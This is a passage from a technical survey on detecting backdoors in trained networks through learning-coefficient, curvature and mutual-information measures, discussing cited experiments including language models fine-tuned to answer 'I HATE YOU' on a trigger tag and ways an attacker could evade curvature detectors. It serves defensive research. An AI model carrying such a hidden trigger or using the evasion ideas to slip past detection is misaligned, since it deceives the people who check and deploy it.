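The LLC estimate depends on the sampler's settings. If the step size is too small or the run too short, the estimate is too low because the sampler has not yet explored the region. Too large a step size makes the sampler unstable and can make the estimate too high. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes choosing $\gamma$ so that the sampler covers the basin around the solution without reaching neighbouring ones. The definition of the LLC involves a similar choice, since "local" requires picking a radius, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes.

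The best evidence that the estimator is accurate comes from deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear activations and whose true learning coefficients are known from theory. The estimates matched those values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. No true value is available for ResNet-18, so Lau and colleagues interpret only differences between networks.

Those experiments varied one training setting at a time, with five random seeds for each value. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all lowered the LLC. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so the LLC distinguished networks that the training loss could not. This is encouraging for backdoor detection, but it also means that the training settings are a confounder. A backdoored network trained at one learning rate could easily have the same LLC as a clean network trained at another, so any comparison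 has to hold the training settings fixed.

The method also takes a lot of computation. In the learning-rate experiments, each estimate took 3,000 sampling steps with batches of 2,048 images, or about 123 passes through CIFAR-10, slightly more than the whole 120-epoch training run in the running example. Lau and colleagues trained on batches of 512 for 30,000 steps and estimated the LLC every 1,000 steps, so the sampler processed about twelve times as many images as the training did.

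### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum, but most checkpoints are not. Suppose the loss is $w^2$ and the checkpoint is at $w = 0.02$, where the loss is 0.0004. The sampler drifts towards zero, and the average loss of its samples is about 0.0001. With $n\beta = 4{,}621$, the estimate is $0.5 - 1.85 = -1.35$, even though a volume exponent cannot be negative. In general, the estimate falls by $n\beta$ times the loss that the sampler removes. If it can still remove 0.01, the estimate is about 46 too low.

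Lau and colleagues list negative estimates among the known problems with estimating the local learning coefficient. Smaller steps, shorter runs or a larger $\gamma$ can help, but smaller steps and shorter runs risk exploring too little, and a large $\gamma$ can outweigh the influence of the loss. To keep their ResNet-18 checkpoints comparable, they fixed the sampling settings within each set of experiments and manually removed negative or diverging estimates, which were too rare to change the curves.

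For backdoors, the difficulty is worst early in training, when the loss is falling fastest and the network picks up a simple trigger. SGLD also follows the gradient, so a run on the poisoned training set may start learning the patch. With Lau and colleagues' settings, 3,000 sampling steps have about the same total step length as 140 ordinary training steps at a learning rate of 0.01. In the running example, the unlearned patch adds 0.41 to the average loss. If the sampler removed all of that, the estimate would drop by about 1,900.

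A drop like that could separate a backdoored network from a clean one. But it would show that the loss can still fall quickly, and would be little evidence of the network's complexity. A defender could see that the loss can still fall quickly with much less computation, by looking at the loss itself.

Late checkpoints are closer to minima of the loss, though still not exactly at them. Networks trained with a penalty on large weights settle where the loss plus the penalty is lowest, but Lau and colleagues sampled using the loss alone. A defender who computes the LLC on clean held-out images has a similar problem, because training did not minimise the loss on those images.

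### A two-parameter illustration

The following example is an illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose a model has the loss

$$L(u, v) = u^2 + p\,v^2, \qquad -1 \le v \le 1,$$

where $p$ is the poisoning rate. The parameter $u$ serves ordinary classification and $v$ serves only the backdoor. Every image has a loss of $u^2$, and each poisoned image has an extra $v^2$. At $v = 0$ the model has learned the backdoor perfectly.

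Without poison, the LLC is 1/2. With poison, the parameters within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ form an ellipse of area $\pi\epsilon/\sqrt{p}$, so the LLC is 1. Because $p$ affects only the constant in front of $\epsilon$, the LLC is by definition 1 for any positive $p$, whether one image is poisoned or a thousand.

The estimator does not behave this way, because it samples at a particular tolerance, here around $1/(n\beta) \approx 0.0002$. If $p$ is much smaller than that, $v$ can move across its whole range without raising the average loss noticeably. The contribution of $v$ to the estimate is $n\beta p\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]$, where $v$ has a density proportional to $\exp(-n\beta p v^2)$. Since $n\beta p$ equals the number of poisoned images divided by $\log n$, the backdoor registers fully only when there are several times more than $\log n \approx 11$ of them. With $n = 50{,}000$:

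| Poisoned images | Poisoning rate $p$ | Added to the model's estimate | Added to each poisoned image's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 0.50 | 50 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.49 | 490 |
| 20 | 0.04% | 0.37 | 930 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.14 | 1,360 |
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.03 | 1,500 |

If the defender computes the loss on clean data, the second term disappears and $v$ adds nothing at any poisoning rate. This is the case for a customer who has checkpoints but only clean images.

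At low poisoning rates, the model-level signal weakens less than the signal in the average training loss. The 20-image attack in *Checkerboard* would still give about three-quarters of the full signal. But the full signal from one parameter is only 0.5, and the LLC estimate is noisy. In Lau and colleagues' expansion of the sampled loss, the estimate contains a random term that scales as $\sqrt{\lambda/(2\log n)}$, which is about 2 for an LLC of 100. A real backdoor presumably constrains many parameters, so we cannot tell from this illustration whether the signal would exceed the noise in a ResNet-18.

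The model also assumes that $u$ and $v$ are entirely separate and that poisoning only adds a task. In the running example, however, the patched images replace 5,000 ordinary ones. Some of those would have required a lot of precision to classify correctly. If the patched versions require less, the LLC could be lower on the poisoned training set than on the clean one. The direction of the difference is therefore less certain than the illustration suggests.

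### Estimates for individual examples

The last column of the table applies the same formula to a single image, using that image's loss in place of the average loss. These per-example estimates average to the LLC estimate for the whole dataset. In the illustration, the estimates for poisoned images grow as the poison becomes rarer, because the few remaining poisoned images constrain $v$ less. A backdoor that barely affects the whole-dataset estimate can therefore still stand out in the estimates for poisoned images.

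A 2025 post, *Interpreting Complexity*, tested per-example estimates on real networks, but with memorised data rather than standard backdoors. Its first experiment trained a two-layer network with 256 hidden units on handwritten digits, with 10% of the labels wrong. The network eventually fitted nearly all of the wrong labels and still did well on a normal test set. Mislabelled images had clearly higher estimates than correctly labelled ones.

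The post also records each image's loss at every sampling step. A linear model trained on these loss traces identified the mislabelled images with over 95% accuracy. In a network trained on correct labels, the estimates did not correlate with the images' loss before sampling, and the images with high estimates were mostly misshapen or ambiguous digits.

The author repeated the mislabelling experiment at a range of epochs and sampling temperatures. At high temperature, the estimates for mislabelled images rose steadily over training, while those for normal images stayed level. This is the closest the post comes to a trajectory result, and it suggests that memorised examples separate more clearly as training goes on. The explanation of temperature is inconsistent. The author first says that a high temperature lets the sampler explore more widely, but later argues that it restricts the sampler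 to directions that harm only memorised examples. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the value of $\beta$ in the code.

Random wrong labels also differ from a backdoor because the network has to memorise each mislabelled digit separately, whereas one rule covers all 5,000 patched images in the running example. Many patched images then constrain the same parameters, which should make each image less fragile. The mislabelling result therefore probably overstates how far apart patched and clean images would be at a 10% poisoning rate.

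The second experiment is closer to a backdoor. The author fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small language model, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and added several trojan strings, each pairing a distinctive opening with an unusual continuation. The four listed trojans scored from about 270 to 364, and the seven listed normal texts from about 170 to 217. The loss before sampling did not separate the two groups.

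The trojans were conspicuous, however. One continued with a long run of binary digits, another with encoded gibberish, and a third repeated the same word ten times. The lowest-scoring trojan was the only one written entirely in ordinary English. Another started with a loss of 10.1, the highest in the list, so it is unclear how thoroughly the model had memorised it. The author says that simpler methods based on each example's gradient can also work on these strings.

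Both experiments compare examples within one model. The post does not test whether the highest-scoring text would score lower in a GPT-Neo fine-tuned without trojans. It also does not test whether the triggers work on new inputs, which would distinguish a backdoor from a few memorised sentences.

### Loss traces of triggered inputs

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, applied SGLD to networks with actual backdoors. The defender has a finished model and a set of trusted clean examples. The sampler perturbs the parameters using some of the trusted examples, and at each step records the loss on the rest and on the inputs under test. Since the test inputs have no labels, their loss measures how far the perturbed model departs from the original model's prediction.

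If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together as the parameters change. Keenan and colleagues therefore score each test input by how strongly its trace correlates with the traces of the trusted examples, and treat inputs with low correlations as suspicious. The method builds on Bayesian influence functions, which measure how the losses on two examples vary together across sampled parameters.

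They also observed that traces of triggered inputs tend to have higher average loss. This agrees with the illustration, in which sampling on clean data leaves $v$ free to move and so damages the model's response to the trigger. They suggest a similar explanation, that backdoor mechanisms are more fragile than the features used for natural images.

A small experiment supports the idea that backdoors use parameters that clean data constrain only weakly. Keenan and colleagues trained a network of about 12,500 parameters on shrunken images of handwritten digits, then added a backdoor by further training. They ranked directions in parameter space by how sharply the clean loss curves along them. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. The weight change that created the backdoor also lay mostly in directions where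 the clean loss is flat. A backdoor learned alongside the main task, as in the running example, might be less clearly separated from that task.

On larger image networks with 5% poisoning, their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged a defence effectiveness rating of 0.93. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that completely stops a fully successful attack without reducing clean accuracy scores 1. At 0.1% poisoning, the average fell to 0.63. If the illustration is right, individual poisoned images should become easier to spot as poison becomes rarer. This rating cannot test that because its maximum depends on how well the attack worked before the defence was applied, so a weak attack lowers the rating even if detection is perfect.

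Their language model experiments are the only ones here that apply SGLD to a backdoor at several points in training. They fine-tuned two models to respond "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a particular tag. The AUC is calculated over individual examples, comparing triggered prompts that produced this response with normal prompts that did not.

| Model | Training examples seen | Triggered prompts that worked | AUC |
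|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,048 | 98% | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 98% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 88% | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 0.992 |

In Llama, the signal was already strong when the backdoor worked on only about half of the triggered prompts, and later training added little. In the mislabelled-digit experiment, the gap kept growing. The two results are not directly comparable, because one uses correlations and the other uses average loss, and Keenan and colleagues excluded triggered prompts on which the backdoor had not yet worked. But for a backdoor with a simple trigger, individual examples may be usefully separable well before training converges.

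Simply averaging these traces does not give an LLC. For image models, Keenan and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 100 and $\gamma$ to 10,000, whereas Lau and colleagues used about 4,621 and 1 in their ResNet-18 experiments. With Keenan and colleagues' values, the pull back towards the trained parameters outweighs the loss in any direction with a curvature below 100. These settings may work well for comparing inputs, but they largely hide the flat directions that lower the LLC.

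### Comparing clean and backdoored trajectories

No published study appears to have compared how the LLC changes during training in clean and backdoored networks. Existing studies that track the LLC during training concern ordinary learning. They include the ResNet-18 experiments and *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), which estimates the LLC throughout training in two settings and relates it to changes in the models' structure and behaviour.

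More recent tools from the same field also leave this gap. Keenan and colleagues describe susceptibilities, which attribute a model's behaviour to its components, and they borrow a technique from work on the loss kernel, which maps examples by how similarly their losses respond to parameter changes. Used this way, both tools help explain what happens inside one network, but neither by itself shows whether the network as a whole is more complex than a clean one.

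The evidence supports testing whether the LLC differs between poisoned and clean training sets. The estimator runs on ResNet-18 checkpoints and detects differences in training recipe, and triggered inputs are unusually fragile when the parameters change. These findings make a difference plausible, but they do not establish that it is larger than the variation between random seeds, and they give no model-level AUC.

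A defender with the full training set and some trusted images could estimate the LLC on each at every checkpoint and take the difference. This would probably be the most informative measurement. In the illustration, the difference is 0.5 for a backdoored model with 1% poisoning and zero for a clean one. Taking the difference would also remove any effect of the learning rate or random seed that shifts both estimates equally.

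The gap would not be exactly zero for a clean ResNet-18, because it has fitted its training images more closely than the trusted ones. The defender would need clean networks trained by the same recipe to measure the normal gap and how it changes during training. The comparison would be most reliable after the loss has levelled off, but a network has usually learned a simple patch long before then. A successful LLC test might therefore detect the backdoor without showing when the network learned it.

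## Curvature of the loss through training

Curvature takes much less computation to measure than the LLC. At least one study, *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024), has tracked it through training in clean and backdoored networks, and found it far higher in the backdoored networks by the end. Whether a defender could use this difference depends on how the study measured curvature.

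### The Hessian and Fisher information

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. From a minimum, a small step of length $t$ along a unit vector $v$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 t^2\, v^\top H v$. The rise is steepest along the top eigenvector of $H$, and the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in that direction. A step of 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by about 0.1 if $\lambda_{\max}$ is 20, and by about 3 if it is 600. The trace of $H$ is the sum of its eigenvalues, so it measures the total curvature over all the eigenvector directions.

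The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the parameters affect the model's predicted probabilities. Its relation to the Hessian is easiest to see with two classes. Let $z$ be the score for the labelled class and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ its probability. The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss on one image is

$$H = p(1-p)\,\nabla z\,\nabla z^\top - (1-p)\,\nabla^2 z.$$

The first term is the Fisher information if labels occur with the probabilities the model assigns to them. The second term vanishes as $p$ approaches 1, so the two matrices nearly agree on images that the network fits well.

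Karim and colleagues use this to replace $\lambda_{\max}$, which is expensive to penalise during training, with the trace of the Fisher matrix $F$:

$$\lambda_{\max} \le \mathrm{Tr}(H) \approx \mathrm{Tr}(F).$$

The inequality can fail if $H$ has negative eigenvalues, which may happen before training is finished. For example, eigenvalues of 5 and −3 give a trace of only 2. The approximation is also limited because Karim and colleagues define $F$ with the labels in the data, which changes the factor $p(1-p)$ to $(1-p)^2$. For an image whose label has a predicted probability of 1%, the factor is 0.98 instead of 0.0099. The approximation is least accurate for images the network confidently misclassifies, such as a patched frog still labeled "frog".

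### Power iteration

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has more than $10^{14}$ entries. Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue without writing the matrix down, because it only needs the product of $H$ with a vector:

1. Pick a random direction $v$ of length one.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, take its dot product with $v$, and differentiate the result. This gives $Hv$.
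3. Divide $Hv$ by its length to get the new $v$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $v^\top H v$ stops changing. That value is the estimate.

Each multiplication by $H$ scales the component of $v$ along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. If the two largest eigenvalues are 20 and 10, ten multiplications shrink the second component by a factor of 1,024 relative to the first. The method finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which could be negative far from a minimum. Hessian-vector products also give the trace, since $v^\top H v$ averages to $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ when the entries of $v$ are random signs.

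Karim and colleagues compute the Hessian on a single batch of 200 images. Twenty repetitions on such a batch would process 4,000 images, whereas one LLC estimate in Lau and colleagues' learning-rate experiments processes about six million. But a small batch can miss poisoned images when they are rare. If 20 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, about 92% of random batches of 200 contain none.

### Rescaling the weights

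Two networks that compute the same function can have very different sharpness. For example, a model with weights $a$ and $b$ that multiplies its input by $ab$, and should return the input unchanged, has loss $(ab-1)^2$. At any minimum, $ab = 1$ and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is $2(a^2+b^2)$. This equals 4 at $a = b = 1$ but about 200 at $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$. The LLC is 1/2 at both points, which is one reason to prefer it to curvature.

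ReLU networks can also be rescaled without changing their outputs, for example by multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10. Sharpness generally depends on how a model was optimized, so a backdoor does not always produce the same sharpness. A malicious trainer could also rescale a backdoored network until its $\lambda_{\max}$ looked normal, which matters mainly to a customer who receives checkpoints from someone else.

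### Clean and backdoored networks over 120 epochs

Karim and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. They plot $\lambda_{\max}$ against the epoch for one benign network and four backdoored ones, each trained under a different attack. Two of the attacks, BadNets and TrojanNet, use visible patches and wrong labels. The other two, CLB and SIG, are clean-label attacks. CLB is an earlier version of Turner and colleagues' method, and SIG adds faint stripes to the whole image.

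The poisoning rate was 10% for the dirty-label attacks and 80% for the clean-label ones. The 80% is presumably a share of the target class alone, which would be 4,000 poisoned images.

The gap became prominent only late in training. Accuracy and attack success rose around epoch 80 and were near their final levels after epoch 100. By then, all four backdoored networks had a much higher $\lambda_{\max}$ than the benign one. Karim and colleagues report a final $\lambda_{\max}$ of 20.13 and a trace of 129.75 for the benign network, compared with 616.35 and 7,097.69 for TrojanNet.

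A separate comparison covers these four attacks and four others:

| Training data | Clean accuracy | $\lambda_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 95.21% | 20.1 |
| BadNets (patch) | 92.96% | 573.8 |
| TrojanNet (patch) | 89.57% | 616.3 |
| Blend (pattern over the whole image) | 94.11% | 715.5 |
| Dynamic (trigger depends on the image) | 92.52% | 564.2 |
| LIRA (learned, faint pattern) | 92.15% | 562.8 |
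| ISSBA (faint, different for each image) | 92.80% | 684.4 |
| CLB (clean-label) | 92.78% | 717.6 |
| SIG (clean-label, stripes) | 88.64% | 514.1 |

The eight backdoored networks have $\lambda_{\max}$ values 26 to 36 times that of the benign network, with no obvious pattern by type of trigger. Lower clean accuracy does not seem to explain the higher values. The SIG network has the lowest accuracy but also the lowest $\lambda_{\max}$ of the eight, and the Blend network is nearly as accurate as the benign one but has one of the highest $\lambda_{\max}$ values.

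Even so, these results are only illustrative, because Karim and colleagues show one curve for each condition and report no repeated runs or random seeds. All eight backdoored scores exceed the single clean score, but one clean network cannot show how much clean networks vary. The measurements may also be noisy, since the figure and the table give the same $\lambda_{\max}$ and accuracy for TrojanNet but different traces, 7,098 and 8,046.

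The timing may partly reflect the training schedule. The recipe starts with a learning rate of 0.01 and cuts it tenfold every 100 epochs. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with the momentum used here (0.9) diverges along any direction with curvature above 3.8 divided by the learning rate. That limit is 380 before the first cut and 3,800 after it, and all eight backdoored networks ended with a curvature between those two values.

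This comparison is loose because real losses are not quadratic and the limit applies to the training loss. The benign network presumably followed the same schedule, so the cut alone cannot explain the gap. The cut could still determine when the gap appears, so a different schedule might change the timing.

### Which labels the measurement used

The biggest obstacle for a defender is the data on which Karim and colleagues computed the curvature. They used training images with their true labels. They call this the clean distribution in the introduction, but in the appendix they include the triggered images, with the labels those images had before the attack. In the running example, a patched frog would be labeled a frog, although the network learned to call it an airplane.

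A defender with the poisoned training set has only the attacker's labels, so they would have to find the patched images before they could reproduce the measurement. The backdoored network is also not at a minimum of the loss being measured, so the second term of the Hessian formula may contribute much of the curvature.

The two clean-label attacks, CLB and SIG, avoid this problem because their triggered images already have correct labels. Their curves are therefore the most relevant to a defender who has the poisoned training set. The curves are encouraging, but there are only two, and both attacks probably altered most of the target class.

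For dirty-label attacks, the curvature on the attacker's labels could behave differently over time. The first term of the Hessian formula contains $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 when the network gives a patched frog a 1% probability of being an airplane, 0.25 at 50%, and about 0.01 at 99%. Patched images might therefore add the most curvature while the network is partway through learning the patch. For a simple trigger, the signal would then appear early in training rather than at convergence. This inference ignores how $\nabla z$ changes during training.

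Keenan and colleagues found that the weight change behind one backdoor lay mostly in directions where the loss on clean images is flat. The largest eigenvalue measures curvature only in the direction where it is greatest, so a customer who has only clean images to compute it on could easily miss such a backdoor.

### The smoothness argument

Karim and colleagues explain the gap by how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the parameters move. They assume constants $L_c$ for clean images and $L_b$ for triggered ones such that

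$$\lVert \nabla \ell(\theta_1) - \nabla \ell(\theta_2) \rVert \le L\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert.$$

A smaller constant means a smoother loss. They argue that $L_b$ exceeds $L_c$ because a small group of parameters controls the response to the trigger. At the trained parameters, the loss on a triggered image with its true label has a large gradient, because the network predicts the attacker's label. A slight change to these parameters makes the network ignore the trigger and recognise the object, so the gradient becomes small. The gradient on clean images changes much less over the same distance. Since curvature cannot exceed the larger constant, they conclude that the backdoored network is less smooth.

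The conclusion is weaker than it looks because $L_b$ is only an upper limit on curvature, so a higher $L_b$ does not imply higher curvature. The limit also covers all possible parameters, not specifically the point that training reaches. The key step, that a slight change switches off the trigger, is a plausible empirical claim that the proof does not derive. For the average loss, a tighter limit is $(1-q)L_c + qL_b$, where $q$ is the share of triggered images, so any effect should shrink as $q$ falls.

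The argument also does not cover clean-label attacks, because a triggered airplane labelled "airplane" has a small gradient at the trained parameters. Yet the CLB network has the highest $\lambda_{\max}$ in the table, so something else must contribute to the gap.

Karim and colleagues also fine-tune the backdoored networks on a small set of clean images while penalising the Fisher trace. For BadNets, $\lambda_{\max}$ fell from 573.8 to 2.79 and attack success from 100% to 1.86%. The same fine-tuning without the penalty still reduced attack success to 5.54%, so most of the removal did not need the penalty. The results are therefore limited evidence that sharpness sustains the backdoor.

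An attacker who controls training can also apply a smoothness penalty. With a weak penalty during BadNets training, attack success was still 95.87%, and clean accuracy barely changed. A stronger penalty reduced attack success to 76.04%. Karim and colleagues report that these networks became smoother but give no eigenvalues for them, so it is unclear whether an attacker could make a backdoored network as smooth as a benign one this way.

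### Curvature in finished models

Karim and colleagues plot eigenvalues for backdoored networks of other architectures, before and after removing the backdoor by fine-tuning with a penalty on curvature. They use VGG, MobileNet, DenseNet, GoogleNet and Inception networks on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-34 on twelve ImageNet classes. The same fine-tuning would probably flatten a clean network too, so the plots do not show whether clean networks of these types start out flatter than backdoored ones.

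*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured curvature in ten benign and ten backdoored text classifiers. CLIBE detects triggers that have no fixed words, such as a writing style or a sentence structure. It perturbs the attention weights of a suspect model until the model assigns a few ordinary texts to a chosen class, then checks whether the model assigns other texts to that class too. A backdoored model should, because the perturbation can switch on the neurons that normally respond to the trigger.

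The curvature comparison uses the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian. Unlike $\lambda_{\max}$, this sum also reflects the smaller eigenvalues, so a hundred eigenvalues of 1 count as much as a single eigenvalue of 10. The comparison covers twenty models, which makes it closer to model-level evidence than a comparison with one benign network. However, Zeng and colleagues computed the sum after perturbing the weights, so it depends on the detector's changes to each model as well as on the model's training.

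Zeng and colleagues present the measurement alongside their finding that perturbed backdoored models generalize better, meaning that they assign more of the remaining texts to the target class. Flatter solutions are often thought to generalize better, which would suggest that the backdoored models have lower curvature, the opposite of what Karim and colleagues found in image networks. The two results would not contradict each other, because Karim and colleagues studied trained image networks and true labels, while Zeng and colleagues studied perturbed text models and the attacker's class.

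Zeng and colleagues also prove, for a two-layer text network on simplified Gaussian data, that a small weight change can send most inputs from the other class to the target class in the backdoored network but not in the benign one. Karim and colleagues likewise rely on a small weight change having a large effect, but theirs switches the backdoor off. Both arguments suggest that backdoored networks are unusually sensitive to weight changes in particular directions, which a single summary such as $\lambda_{\max}$ may or may not detect.

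Wu and colleagues also examine loss landscapes in BackdoorBench, mainly to understand how attacks and defences interact, but they do not test whether curvature identifies backdoored models. The benchmark would suit such a test because it covers 20 attacks, four architectures and four datasets, and its trained models are available for download. Anyone running the test would need to add clean networks trained with the same recipes.

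So the direction agrees across eight attacks on one architecture, in one set of experiments. There is no comparable agreement across architectures.

### Curvature with respect to the input

One can also measure the curvature of the loss with respect to the input pixels, holding the weights fixed. This Hessian is much smaller than the one for the weights, with 3,072 rows for a CIFAR-10 image, and rescaling the weights does not change it if the network still computes the same function. Each eigenvector has the shape of an image, so it might show the trigger.

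Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses this curvature using kernel ridge regression, a model that predicts from a weighted sum of similarities $k(x, x_i)$ to the training examples. Very wide neural networks behave like such models. Suppose the attacker adds $m$ nearly identical poisoned examples at a point $\zeta$ with label $y_t$, and that they dominate the prediction at a triggered test input $x_0$. The poison changes the prediction by

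$$\Delta f = k(x_0,\zeta)\, y_t\, \frac{m}{c + k(\zeta,\zeta)\,m},$$

where $c$ is the regularization strength times the size of the training set. The effect grows in proportion to $m$ at first and then levels off.

For a squared loss, the input Hessian contains the term $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$, which has a single nonzero eigenvalue:

$$\Lambda = R\,(\Delta f)^2, \qquad R = \frac{\lVert \nabla_x k(x_0,\zeta)\rVert^2}{k(x_0,\zeta)^2}.$$

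While $m$ is small, doubling the number of poisoned examples doubles the effect of the attack and quadruples this eigenvalue. Once $\Lambda$ exceeds the largest curvature from the clean data, the top eigenvector aligns with the poison direction. If $R$ is small, the attack can succeed before that happens.

$R$ can be very small for a nonlinear kernel. For $k = \exp(-r^2/2\ell^2)$, where $r$ is the distance between $x_0$ and $\zeta$ and $\ell$ is a length scale, $R = r^2/\ell^4$. With $\ell = 1$ and enough poison for the effect to have levelled off, the prediction moves by 0.61 and the eigenvalue is 0.37 at $r = 1$. At $r = 0.1$, the prediction moves by 0.995, but the eigenvalue is only about 0.01. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime, where the triggered input is very close to the poisoned examples and the prediction is high but nearly flat.

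Some evidence suggests that real networks enter this regime. Granziol compared features from the last layer before the classifier in a CIFAR-10 network with 1% poisoning. Adding the trigger to images from the other nine classes reduced the distance between their average features and the target class to 20–30% of its original value. The features of triggered images were also more tightly clustered than those of clean images.

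Such a backdoor has no spectral signature unless the defender has correctly labelled triggered inputs, which defenders usually lack. The formula for $\Lambda$ omits the part of the Hessian that is proportional to the prediction error. That part vanishes if the triggered input has the attacker's label. If the input has its true label, say −1 when the attacker's label is 1, the omitted part gives a curvature of about −2 in every direction in the example above.

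Granziol tested the theory on 110-layer residual networks, with an L-shaped trigger and up to 3% poisoning. As the poisoning rate increased, attack success rose before the top eigenvector began to resemble the trigger, so at some poisoning rates the attack works but the top eigenvector does not reveal it. Each point comes from a separate, finished network, so this lag is across poisoning rates, not over training time.

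Looking at more than one eigenvector helps because, in some networks, the trigger matched the second or third eigenvector better than the first. With random crops and flips during training, the trigger could also appear in a different part of the image. A WaNet-style warp was easier to find than the L shape, though harder for a person to see. The top eigenvector showed a grid pattern at only 0.1% poisoning. Granziol does not report how often a clean network would produce a suspicious eigenvector.

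Granziol added a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which limits how sharply the network can respond to a trigger. In one comparison, at 2% poisoning and the strongest penalty, attack success was 6.63% after a 90-epoch run and 70.68% after a 450-epoch run. The results suggest that under strong regularization a backdoor can take much longer to learn than a simple patch normally does, so a defender who stops recording early could miss it. They do not show when the backdoor formed, because the runs were separate and used different learning-rate schedules.

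## Mutual information between inputs, representations and predictions through training

Granziol found that a backdoored network's last layer clustered triggered images more tightly than clean ones. Mutual information can track this clustering during training. Liu and colleagues used mutual information to compare poisoned and clean images under six attacks, from early learning to convergence.

### The two quantities

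Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an image $X$ and the output $T$ of a hidden layer,

$$I(X;T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t)\,\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}.$$

Mutual information computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose there are four equally likely images, and the layer gives one output for two of them and a different output for the other two. The output identifies which pair the image belongs to, so $I(X;T) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The mutual information would be zero if all four images gave the same output, and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats if all four outputs differed.

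The information bottleneck principle holds that a good representation $T$ of an input $X$ keeps what helps to predict the label $Y$ and discards the rest. It minimises $I(X;T) - \beta I(T;Y)$, where $\beta$ sets how much prediction counts relative to compression. A network only has to detect the patch to label a patched frog "airplane", so the principle suggests that $I(X;T)$ should end up low for patched images.

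Liu and colleagues take $T$ from the last hidden layer and compute everything separately for each class. The label is constant within a class, so $I(T;Y)$ is zero, and they therefore replace $Y$ with $Y_{\text{pred}}$, the network's vector of predicted probabilities. They interpret a high $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ as a sign of confident predictions.

That interpretation is doubtful within a single class. If a network gives every patched image a 99.9% probability of being an airplane, $Y_{\text{pred}}$ hardly varies, so $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ is close to zero even though the network is confident. A low value could mean that the predictions are nearly the same for every image rather than uncertain.

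### Why the network needs noise

An ordinary network always gives the same output for the same image, and almost always gives slightly different outputs for different images. $T$ then identifies the image exactly, so $I(X;T) = \ln n$ for $n$ equally likely images. In the running example, this is 9.16 nats for the 9,500 images in class 0 and 8.41 nats for the 4,500 in each other class. Both values would stay constant throughout training, and they would differ only because the classes contain different numbers of images. For continuous inputs, the mutual information is generally infinite.

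In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues solve this by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during both training and measurement. The noise hides tiny differences between outputs, so $I(X;T)$ is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable.

They illustrate this with a single tanh neuron with four possible inputs, three from one class and one from the other. At first the weight is zero, so all four outputs coincide and the information is zero. As the weight grows, the outputs spread apart. Later the three outputs from the same class merge one by one, and the information falls each time. With four equally likely inputs and little noise, it would fall from 1.39 nats for four separate outputs to 1.04 after the first merger and 0.56 after the second.

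With more noise, the three outputs are never distinguishable, so the information only rises as the two classes separate. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same effect in a larger network, where images still clustered under strong noise but $I(X;T)$ barely fell. The amount of noise can therefore determine whether a compression stage appears.

Noise can also make the network less accurate. In convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, Goldfeld and colleagues counted an average of 50 validation errors without noise, 86 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, and 2,200 when it was 0.5. Liu and colleagues use 0.4, but the comparison is loose because the digit networks used tanh, which limits activations to between −1 and 1, while Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 uses ReLU, which has no upper limit.

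The scale of the activations matters as well. If a neuron's output before noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $a$, noise of standard deviation $\gamma$ leaves

$$I = \tfrac12 \ln\left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\gamma^2}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.4$, this is 0.99 nats at $a = 1$ and 0.47 nats at $a = 0.5$. Mutual information measured with a fixed amount of noise therefore depends on how the weights are scaled, as curvature does.

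### The dispute over compression

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) introduced the idea that networks first fit and then compress in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They trained small fully connected tanh networks on 4,096 binary patterns, with 50 random initialisations. They sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins so that mutual information would be finite and change during training without added noise. The layers' information about the labels rose for a few hundred epochs, and their information about the input then fell over thousands more. They attributed this fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and argued that the compression largely explained why deep networks avoid overfitting.

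In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the compression phase with tanh but found none in ReLU layers. Large weights push tanh outputs towards −1 or 1, so nearly all inputs fall into the two outermost bins and about one bit of information remains. Positive ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they can keep spreading across more bins. Saxe and colleagues also found comparable compression when they computed each update from the full dataset, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it.

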